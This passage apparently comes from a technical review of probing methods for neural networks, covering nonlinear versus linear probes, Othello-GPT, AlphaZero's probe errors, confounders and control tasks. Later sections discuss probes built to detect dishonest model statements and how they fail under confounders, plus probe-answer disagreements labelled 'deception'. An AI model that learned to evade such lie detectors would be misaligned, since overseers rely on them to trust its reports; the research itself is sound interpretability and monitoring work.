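*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found something similar in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The study tested whether the activations for a caption encode spatial relations between objects. In the early layers, a neural-network probe did better than a linear one, scoring up to 0.214 on the study's measure, but this advantage was gone by layer 10. The same kind of probe also scored 0.218 when given only an unordered list of the caption's words. A linear probe scored 0.359 on that list, so a more flexible probe doesn't always score higher.

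### An argument for polynomials

Researchers usually choose a family of nonlinear probes by habit or convenience. Lee and Kondor instead derive one from a thought experiment. Suppose two language models give the same score to every possible next token on every input. No one could tell them apart by their behaviour, so if a probe can find a concept in one model, a probe from the same family should be able to find it in the other.

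At the final layer, it is possible to work out how the two models' activations can differ. Each model multiplies its final activation by a readout matrix to get the scores. Write $\gamma(x)$ and $\Lambda$ for the first model's activation and matrix, and $\gamma_*(x)$ and $\Lambda_*$ for the second's. Equal scores mean that

$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

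Let the activations have $d$ coordinates, and let $L$ be the square matrix formed by the rows of $\Lambda$ for $d$ tokens, chosen so that the rows are linearly independent. Let $L_*$ be the matrix formed by the same rows of $\Lambda_*$. If the first model's activations span the whole space, $L_*$ is invertible too. Then $L_*\gamma_*(x) = L\gamma(x)$, so $\gamma_*(x) = L_*^{-1}L\,\gamma(x)$. A single invertible matrix converts one model's activations into the other's for every input. If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the activations can also differ by a fixed shift, so the conversion is an affine map, meaning a linear map followed by a shift.

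A family of probes treats the two models alike if it is stable under affine maps, meaning that for every probe $f(h)$ in the family, $f(Ah+t)$ is also in it. Linear probes meet this condition because $w \cdot (Ah+t) + b$ is also a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Lee and Kondor also require the family to be finite-dimensional, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. They prove that the only nonzero families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 gives the full quadratic ones.

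Functions of a single number $x$ show why other families fail. Shifting $x^2$ gives $(x+t)^2 = x^2 + 2tx + t^2$, which is still a sum of multiples of $x^2$, $x$ and a constant. Shifting $\max(0, x)$ moves its kink, and no finite list of functions can be combined to give every shifted copy. Shifting $e^x$ only multiplies it by a constant, since $e^{x+t} = e^t e^x$, but stretching it gives $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on, each of which would need its own entry on the list.

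The theorem assumes that both models use a linear readout from activations with the same number of coordinates. It applies to the final layer, whereas researchers often probe the middle layers, which Lee and Kondor say may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries. They also prove an approximate version for models whose scores are close but not identical.

The theorem does not show that neural-network probes depend on the choice of coordinates either, because a network with 128 hidden units can absorb any affine map into its first layer and so meets the stability requirement. It fails only the requirement of a finite list, which Lee and Kondor use to express the idea that a probe should be simple, and someone else could define simplicity differently. A more practical concern is that training may be sensitive to the coordinates. When Lee and Kondor retrained probes on a small model's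 activations after 20 random changes of coordinates, the AUROC of the neural-network probes had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.001 for quadratic probes with one product.

### How much nonlinear probes gain

Lee and Kondor report a large gain from quadratic probes in detecting subject–verb agreement. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied them to a subject and a verb, and trained further probes on the 60 scores for each pair. Across three sizes of the language model Pythia, linear probes on these scores reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755, and quadratic probes with one product reached 0.901 to 0.955, a gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points. Full quadratic probes fell in between, apparently because they overfitted.

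This is good evidence that the probes can multiply, but weak evidence about how Pythia represents agreement. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences so that a probe could not succeed by recognizing the sentence. Pythia therefore never processed the two words together, and the comparison happened entirely in the probe. The gain also depends on using the 60 scores as input. On the raw activations of the smallest Pythia model, adding products raised the AUROC only from 0.677 to 0.703.

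For most concepts that researchers have tested in language models, nonlinear probes do little or no better than linear ones. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, probed six models for the misconception behind a wrong answer to a maths question, such as rounding down instead of up. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts all 23 misconceptions equally. Linear probes scored 0.31 to 0.39, where chance is about 0.04. Neural network probes with 128 hidden units scored lower than linear probes in 11 of 12 comparisons and 0.012 higher in the other.

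That result doesn't settle whether misconceptions are linearly encoded, because the dataset had only 565 examples and a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can easily overfit them. Kavuri and colleagues raise this possibility, and their second dataset supports it. It had 15,384 examples, and the probes had to predict which concept a word problem requires. The neural networks beat the linear probes in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032. The examples came from only 3,846 questions, each used four times, so the dataset is smaller than it looks. The linear probes scored 0.73 to 0.80, so a weighted sum of the activations could extract most of what the networks could.

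Results on medical questions are similar. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a neural network's average AUROC for predicting whether medical answers were true was 0.037 higher than a linear probe's, but the gain was clear in only one of 16 conditions. In *MedProb* (2026), replacing linear probes with neural networks changed accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% in one model that answers questions about medical images and from 81.3% to 80.9% in another. Macro-F1 fell by 11 and 5 points, so the networks were worse overall. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) found in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* that linear probes matched nonlinear ones on relations such as "above" and "left of", but both were nearly perfect, which left little room for a difference.

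### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player captures the opponent's discs by enclosing a line of them between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. They then probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty.

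In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), linear probes for the board state never exceeded 75.0% accuracy at any layer, while small neural networks used as nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8%. The model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly in its activations, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe, rather than the model, might have computed the board.

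Nanda and colleagues labeled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" or "white". Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy.

The old labels made colour an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. If $m$ is +1 for my discs and −1 for yours, and $t$ is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the colour is the product $mt$. Even if the model stores both $m$ and $t$ along directions, a linear probe for colour fails in the same way as the one for agreement. The nonlinear probes could succeed by combining $m$ and $t$.

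Researchers could defend the linear representation hypothesis against any counterexample by relabelling, since some choice of labels might always make a linear probe work. In this case there was an independent reason for the new labels. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, not on their colours.

The new directions also worked in interventions. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, the model's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.10 moves, compared with 2.72 without an intervention. Li and colleagues had already achieved 0.12 with more complicated edits that used the nonlinear probe. They were right that the model uses a representation of the board, but they inferred the wrong form from the gap.

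### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts need more than one direction but not a nonlinear probe. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They located the position on the circle with a circular probe, which consists of two linear probes. If the days are numbered $\alpha$ from 0 to 6, one probe predicts $\cos(2\pi\alpha/7)$ and the other predicts $\sin(2\pi\alpha/7)$. These are the coordinates of a point on the circle, whose angle gives the day.

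A single linear probe for the day's number would do badly in this plane, because days 6 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. A linear probe for "Wednesday" would work, because a straight line can separate one vertex of a heptagon from the other six. Whether a linear probe succeeds thus depends on both the question and the geometry. Questions are hardest when their answers alternate around the circle. Lee and Kondor placed $2N$ points on a circle with alternating labels. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, they found that polynomials of degree $N-1$ did no better than chance, while degree $N$ was enough. The agreement square is the case $N = 2$.

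Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which can often answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Moving the activation to another day's position on the circle changed the answer to match, and in early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. They concluded that the models use the circles to do modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again after the seventh day or the twelfth month.

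Two studies from 2026 have narrowed that conclusion. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges months in a circle but doesn't use the circle to calculate. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the results of the earlier interventions, since changing the starting day would change the answer whichever method the model used to add.

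The other study, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), tested whether points between the days on the circle represent times between them. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday, as if the circle tracked time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* found such shifts too, but they were at most 6.3° for clock times, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The evidence favours seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. A circular probe would still return an angle for a point between Monday and Tuesday, but that angle would probably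 not correspond to a time.

### When a gap is informative

If a neural network probe does no better than a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations is probably enough to detect the concept, provided that the neural network probe had enough data to show an advantage and the linear probe's score left room for one. Kavuri and colleagues' first dataset was too small to meet the first condition, and the linear probe's score on Tehenan and colleagues' spatial relations was too high to meet the second.

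A gap in favour of the nonlinear probe is harder to interpret, especially from one layer alone. Training the same probe on the raw input or the embedding layer helps. If it does equally well there, as in PatchTST, the probe is probably computing the concept itself. A linear score that rises from layer to layer until it matches the nonlinear score is more informative, because the network is then putting the concept into linear form. If the linear score never catches up, the labels may combine two things that the network stores separately. The two directions in a quadratic probe with one product can suggest what those things are. In Othello-GPT, they might have pointed to ownership and whose turn it was.

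The two probes also have to be comparable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" and treats a large one as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But its linear score comes from the model's output matrix, without training, while its nonlinear score comes from a trained network. A concept stored along a direction that the output matrix doesn't use would produce a large gap even though a trained linear probe could find it.

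None of this matters much to someone who only wants a detector. Lee and Kondor tested a detector for responses that either comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. This is another exclusive-or, because a refusal is a mistake only if the request was harmless. Given one score for the request's risk and one for refusal, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a quadratic probe with one product term reached 0.976. The quadratic probe is better at detecting these mistakes, whether the language model or the probe combines the two scores.

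## What a probe's errors reveal

The inputs a probe gets wrong can also be informative. In the best-known example, from McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, the positions where one probe made its largest errors shared a feature that any chess player would notice.

### Probing AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its activations did not come from human games. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and a value, its prediction of the game's result. A search program uses both to explore possible continuations. The study covered the network without the search.

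McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. Concepts with a continuous score, such as mobility, had 100,000 training positions and 30,000 test positions. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced positives and negatives, which left at least 50,363 training positions. They used the same positions for every version of AlphaZero, so a change in a probe's score had to come from the network, not from a change in how it played.

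The probes were linear, with an L1 penalty on their weights. For continuous concepts, the measure of success was

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $c_m$ is the human score for position $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average score. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always predicts the average gets 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing also gives 0.

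The researchers fitted separate probes for each layer at many points during a million training steps, then plotted accuracy by concept, layer and training step. Layer 0, which is the raw input, and step 0, which is a network with random weights, serve as controls. As a third control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

The most complicated concept was the total score that Stockfish 8 gives a position using a hand-written formula. Probes could hardly predict this score early in training, but from 64,000 training steps onwards they predicted it with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. Accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, stayed hard to predict throughout.

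For threats, material and imbalance (a term for particular combinations of pieces), accuracy peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or may have encoded it nonlinearly. All the probes were linear, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

The researchers also did the reverse, predicting AlphaZero's value from the human concepts with $\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$. When $c$ held only the differences in piece counts, the weights approached the piece values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen, after about 128,000 steps. When $c$ held broader concepts, material mattered first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between versions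 of AlphaZero and described a similar order.

A second training run from a different random start produced very similar plots. Move choices varied more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to one standard reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to another.

McGrath and colleagues also made a first attempt to find concepts without labels, using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the 256 numbers that a layer holds for each square as a sum of a few shared patterns with no negative weights. They extracted 36 patterns per layer, or 720 in all. One pattern in the first layer tracked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third corresponded to the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to a square. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. Other researchers have since taught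 some of AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

### Twelve queens

An $r^2$ of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance in Stockfish's score unexplained. To find the cause of the errors, McGrath and colleagues took the probe for the total score at layer 10 after a million training steps and examined the test positions where its squared residuals were above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of them the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

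Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White can recapture. Stockfish's formula evaluates the pieces now on the board, so it scores White as down a queen, or about nine pawns, even though material will be level after the recapture. This mistake does little harm to Stockfish's play, because the search follows an exchange to its end before applying the formula. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, interprets the result the same way. According to McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero's search runs to a fixed depth and can stop halfway through an exchange, so the network's evaluation has to allow for the recapture.

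A probe trained to imitate Stockfish ended up closer to AlphaZero, probably because the two engines' evaluations agree in most positions. A probe can then do well by using whatever the network has computed about who is ahead, and this fails only where the evaluations differ.

The pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if White could take Black's queen in one position out of five, the chance of finding this in 12 out of 12 positions would be about four in a billion. The researchers also found the pattern in the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, without tuning the cutoff. Many of the outliers clustered in a two-dimensional map that places similar activations close together.

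Still, the result covers about 15 of the 30,000 positions, so it is weak evidence about the errors in the rest. It also doesn't show that the probe goes wrong whenever a queen can be taken. McGrath and colleagues write that the case is likely to be exceptional, and that many errors probably reflect a simple failure of the probe.

The pattern of errors is more certain than the search-depth explanation for it. AlphaZero's value estimate predicts the final result of the game, and a queen that is about to be captured contributes little to that result, however the search works. Training on results might therefore be enough to produce the same errors.

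More recent studies give better evidence that chess networks can look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) summarize it in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the network represents future moves in the best line of play, and disturbing those representations makes it less likely to choose the right move. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found that probes become less accurate for moves further in the future, and that probes and interventions gave different results for the opponent's moves. These studies make McGrath and colleagues' interpretation more plausible, but they don't show that look-ahead caused the 12 errors.

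### Five possible causes

A large residual has at least five possible causes, and only one of them is a real difference between the human concept and the network's.

When a probe disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. To check, someone can relabel the worst errors, mixed with randomly chosen inputs, without seeing the probe's predictions. Relabelling only the errors would favour the probe, because nobody would look for mistakes in the labels it agreed with. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had language models write conclusions to logical arguments. A keyword rule marked 15.7% of the conclusions correct, but two stronger models marked only 5.5% correct. Probes had predicted the keyword labels well, because those labels depended partly on how an answer was worded. Bad labels can therefore make a probe look better than it is, as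 well as worse.

A probe may fail because the information is absent from the activations. Researchers can try other layers, other token positions, more examples and more flexible probes, but a failed search does not prove absence. It is stronger evidence if the same probe succeeds on an easier version of the task. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid to a model with 0.6 billion parameters and asked whether a proposed final position was right. The wrong proposals were the endpoints of other paths, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was right. A probe for the correct answer reached an AUROC of 0.704 for paths of two or three moves but only 0.581 for four to six, so the model had probably failed to track the ant's position on the longer paths.

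A probe may make errors because it is too simple or because the penalty on its weights is too heavy. McGrath and colleagues imagine a chess network with one number per square, positive when a queen on that square can be taken. A probe needs all 64 numbers to detect whether any queen can be taken, but a strong L1 penalty might leave only the weights for squares where queens are often taken. The probe would then make errors when the queen is on a square where it is rarely taken. To test for these problems, one can weaken the penalty or allow products of coordinates, then check whether the residuals on the same held-out inputs shrink.

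A more specific check for penalties uses the training residuals. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, leaves training residuals that are uncorrelated with every coordinate of the activation, and therefore with every weighted sum of the coordinates. If a linear probe can detect a feature and the residuals still correlate with that feature, the penalty may be responsible. This applies to the 12 queens, because linear probes could tell with high accuracy whether a player could take the opponent's queen. The penalty may have contributed to those errors, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. The right correction is about nine pawns when White is recapturing a queen and close to zero when the queens are about to be traded evenly, so no single weight on "the queen can be taken" fits both cases.

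The probe may have learned a confounder. As with "The keys on the table", the test is to use inputs in which the concept and the suspected confounder disagree. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this for eight published types of probe meant to detect true or dishonest statements. They suspected that some of these probes respond to whether a model has followed its instructions. The instruction was to answer in square brackets, but the true answer came in round brackets and the false answer in square ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes ranked the false answers above the true ones more often than not, most of them with an AUROC below 0.2.

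A new probe, whose training data included instructions to give false answers, scored 1.000 on this test and on two others for different confounders. Its training data were designed to separate truth from these confounders, so those scores are unsurprising, but it also did best at detecting falsehoods from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. On another model, Gemma 4, one older probe scored almost perfectly on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt, so there must be other confounders. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), ordinary held-out data can fail to show which of several candidate concepts a probe detects. When nobody has a particular confounder in mind, one option is to train a second probe on the first one's false positives.

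Finally, the network may represent a concept similar but not identical to the human one. The evidence for this is strongest when the errors share a feature that predicts new errors, persist when the probe changes, and match the network's own output. For the 12 queens, one could check whether AlphaZero's value for the positions is also much more favorable to White than the score from Stockfish's formula.

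The same thing can be called a confounder or a real difference, depending on what someone wants to measure. AlphaZero's evaluation usually correlates with Stockfish's score but isn't identical to it. Someone trying to detect Stockfish's score would call AlphaZero's evaluation a confounder, though a person who wants to know who is winning could reasonably prefer it.

### Testing a suspected feature

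McGrath and colleagues found their pattern by looking at the positions. A researcher who suspects a particular feature can also measure how much of the residual variance it accounts for. This example uses invented numbers. Scores are in pawns, from White's point of view, and each residual is the formula's score minus the probe's prediction.

| Position | Formula | Probe | Residual | Can White take the queen? |
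|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | no |
| B | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.3 | no |
| C | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | no |
| D | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | no |
| E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | no |
| F | −9.2 | −0.7 | −8.5 | yes |
| G | −8.7 | −1.2 | −7.5 | yes |
| H | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | yes |

The residuals average −2.06, and their squared distances from this average add up to 95.2. If we predict each residual from the last column, the best prediction is the average of its group, which is 0 for the five "no" positions and −5.5 for the three "yes" positions. The squared errors of these predictions add up to 38.5, so this one feature accounts for 60% of the residual variance.

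Most of what is left comes from position H, where the queens attack each other and the trade would be even. In F and G, White has just lost a queen and can take one back. The feature "White is a queen down and can recapture" is true only of F and G, and it removes 99% of the variance.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because F and G account for nearly all the variance. Any feature that picked out just these two would also remove 99% of it, even an irrelevant one such as "the game was played in Valencia". When a few errors are extreme and the list of candidate features is long, at least one feature will usually fit. The researcher should therefore choose a feature first and then test it on new positions.

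### A network against a formula

Researchers can compare a network directly with the handwritten formula in Stockfish itself. Since version 12, the engine has been able to evaluate positions with a small neural network called NNUE, which made it about 80 Elo points stronger when introduced. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used version 14.1, which still contained the handwritten formula. They ran both the network and the formula on 100,000 positions.

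They first predicted the network's score from a weighted sum of the formula's terms, which they report explained less than half of the variance. To see which terms mattered, they calculated each term's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to $r^2$ when added to different combinations of the other terms. King safety contributed 0.086 when predicting the formula's score but only 0.019 when predicting the network's. Material contributed the most in both cases, at 0.573 and 0.412 respectively.

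These values should add up to the total $r^2$. They add up to 1.00 for the formula, as expected, but to 0.75 for the network, which doesn't fit with "less than half". It is therefore unclear whether the human terms miss a quarter of the variance or more than half of it.

Despite the low value for king safety, the network does evaluate it, but differently from the formula and apparently better. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions in which one evaluation gave White a clear advantage and the other gave it to Black. The network was better at recognizing forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, while the formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately.

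The disagreements in these positions are between two outputs, so a heavy penalty or an overly simple probe can't have caused them. They are also relevant to the 12 queens. NNUE only evaluates positions and doesn't learn to choose moves, yet it detects threats that the formula needs a search to find. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a network can learn such tactics without learning which moves to play. This makes it less likely that explaining AlphaZero's errors requires its particular combination of network and search.

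### When a model's answers disagree with a probe

A probe for truth can also be compared with a language model's own answer. When the model gives a false answer while a probe on its activations favours the true one, that disagreement is not enough to conclude that the model is lying.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and model answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of factual questions and statements. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe rates "no" as more likely. The probes were more accurate than the answers for both models on all three datasets. The gap was small for the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ (62.5% against 61.8% for GPT-J) and large for the statements in CREAK (71.0% against 50.4%).

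Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the answer each were. In most, at least one of the two was uncertain. Often the answer was confidently wrong while the probe was uncertain. In other cases, the probe and the answer were each better on different questions, so combining them helped. On science questions, the combination raised GPT-J's accuracy to 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the answers alone. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong were common only in CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues follow earlier work in labeling these cases "deception", but do not claim that the models intend to deceive.

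The probes also learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any, which gave the probes an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two of the datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third.

The near-chance answers on CREAK may have a simple cause, which Villuri and colleagues demonstrated on a different task. They gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, which it did in half of the 1,200 cases. The smallest model answered "yes" every time, yet a probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions. They then looked at the yes–no margin, the model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no".

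| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of answers | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

In the smallest model, the margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was always above zero, so the model always answered "yes". Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave 81.4%, mostly by shifting the margins back towards zero. The largest model instead gave 113 replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no".

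This suggests a test for any such disagreement. If the margin ranks the cases well, the disagreement comes from the threshold. If only the probe ranks them well, the information is in the activations but doesn't reach the output. If neither does, there may be no information to find, as with the longer ant paths. For the logic task, most of the gap came from the threshold, and the rest shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest.

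Even the probe's score of 0.96 partly reflects cues other than logic. A probe on the smallest model still scored 0.817 when the premises were removed from the input, apparently because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion swapped the roles in a sentence without changing its words. In those cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

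A shifted threshold can't explain every gap, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each and measured how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. A linear probe ranked the answers better than any of the output-based scores they tried, by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

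Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. The probe was again trained on labelled answers, unlike the output-based scores, so this training may explain some of the gap.

In chess, it is easier to show that a network computed the right answer but didn't output it. Sandmann and colleagues applied the final stage of Leela's network to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Probes could still decode the third move of the winning line in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In 97.0% of cases, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move higher, which conflicted with its final choice of move.

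The winning move in these puzzles usually involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quieter move, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. When they changed the activations to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. But on a general set of puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the network more aggressive, which tends to help in puzzles, rather than from restoring a solution it had already found.

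## Testing whether a probe found the intended concept and whether the model uses it

A probe that predicts a concept well on new examples may have learned a confounder instead. Even a probe for the right concept may read information that the network never uses. Researchers use controls to check for confounders and interventions to check whether the network uses the information. In an intervention, they change the activations during a run and see whether the output changes.

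### Control tasks

One early control measures how well the same kind of probe can learn meaningless labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For their control task, they randomly assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "table" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing which one goes with each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

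| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real labels. But the large network could memorize random labels almost as well as it learned the real ones, so its high score is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not reliably help.

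Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize.

If so, the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a new kind of probe, which reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although another test in the same study had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single label in the control task, so the best solution to that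 task is a lookup table. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations. This total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so memorizing labels increases it.

None of these measures can detect a confounder. A probe that tracks the nearest noun instead of the subject can still have high selectivity, because it can do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. High selectivity is therefore a sign that the activations encode something correlated with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property itself.

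Researchers can rule out a particular confounder by designing a control around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which kept the relationship between position and label but removed any other relationship between activation and label. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

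### Probes trained on false positives

Often nobody knows in advance which confounder to look for. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, used a probe's own mistakes to get around this. They worked with ResNet50, a network that classifies images, and 148 concepts for objects such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each concept they did the following:

1. They trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
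2. They ran the probe on further images without the object until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them.
3. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from other images without the object.
4. They tested both probes on the original task, with 100 new images of each kind.

The second probe was trained without any images of the object, yet it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe and 50% for guessing. The mean cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

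Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the first probe's accuracy comes from features that accompany the object but are not part of it. Their probe for "car", for example, responded to roads and vegetation. The 74% supports a slightly different conclusion. A probe can reach that accuracy without any examples of its concept, so an accuracy in this range is poor evidence that the probe has found the concept.

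The cosine of 0.62 is harder to interpret because the first probe selected the second one's positive examples. If we trained a probe to pick out the images that score highly along any given direction, its direction would tend to resemble the original. Repeating the procedure from random directions would show how much of the 0.62 comes from this selection. The false positives may also share real features with the object, as trucks do with cars.

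The second direction can help to clean up the first. If $v$ is the first direction and $u$ is the second, each of length 1, then $v - (u \cdot v)u$ is the part of $v$ orthogonal to $u$. At a cosine of 0.62, this removes about 38% of the squared length of $v$. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each direction for "car", and the images for the cleaned direction showed much less road and vegetation.

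### Measuring the match with a concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose three measures of how well a direction matches the intended concept. The first, hard accuracy, is the accuracy on test images with their backgrounds replaced by random scenes. A probe for "horse" that relies on pasture should fail on these. The standard probe's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, barely better than guessing. Part of this drop may come from the editing, because an object pasted into a random scene looks unlike any photograph in the training set. If the editing also shifted every score up or down, it would push many images across the probe's threshold, so the AUROC would also be useful.

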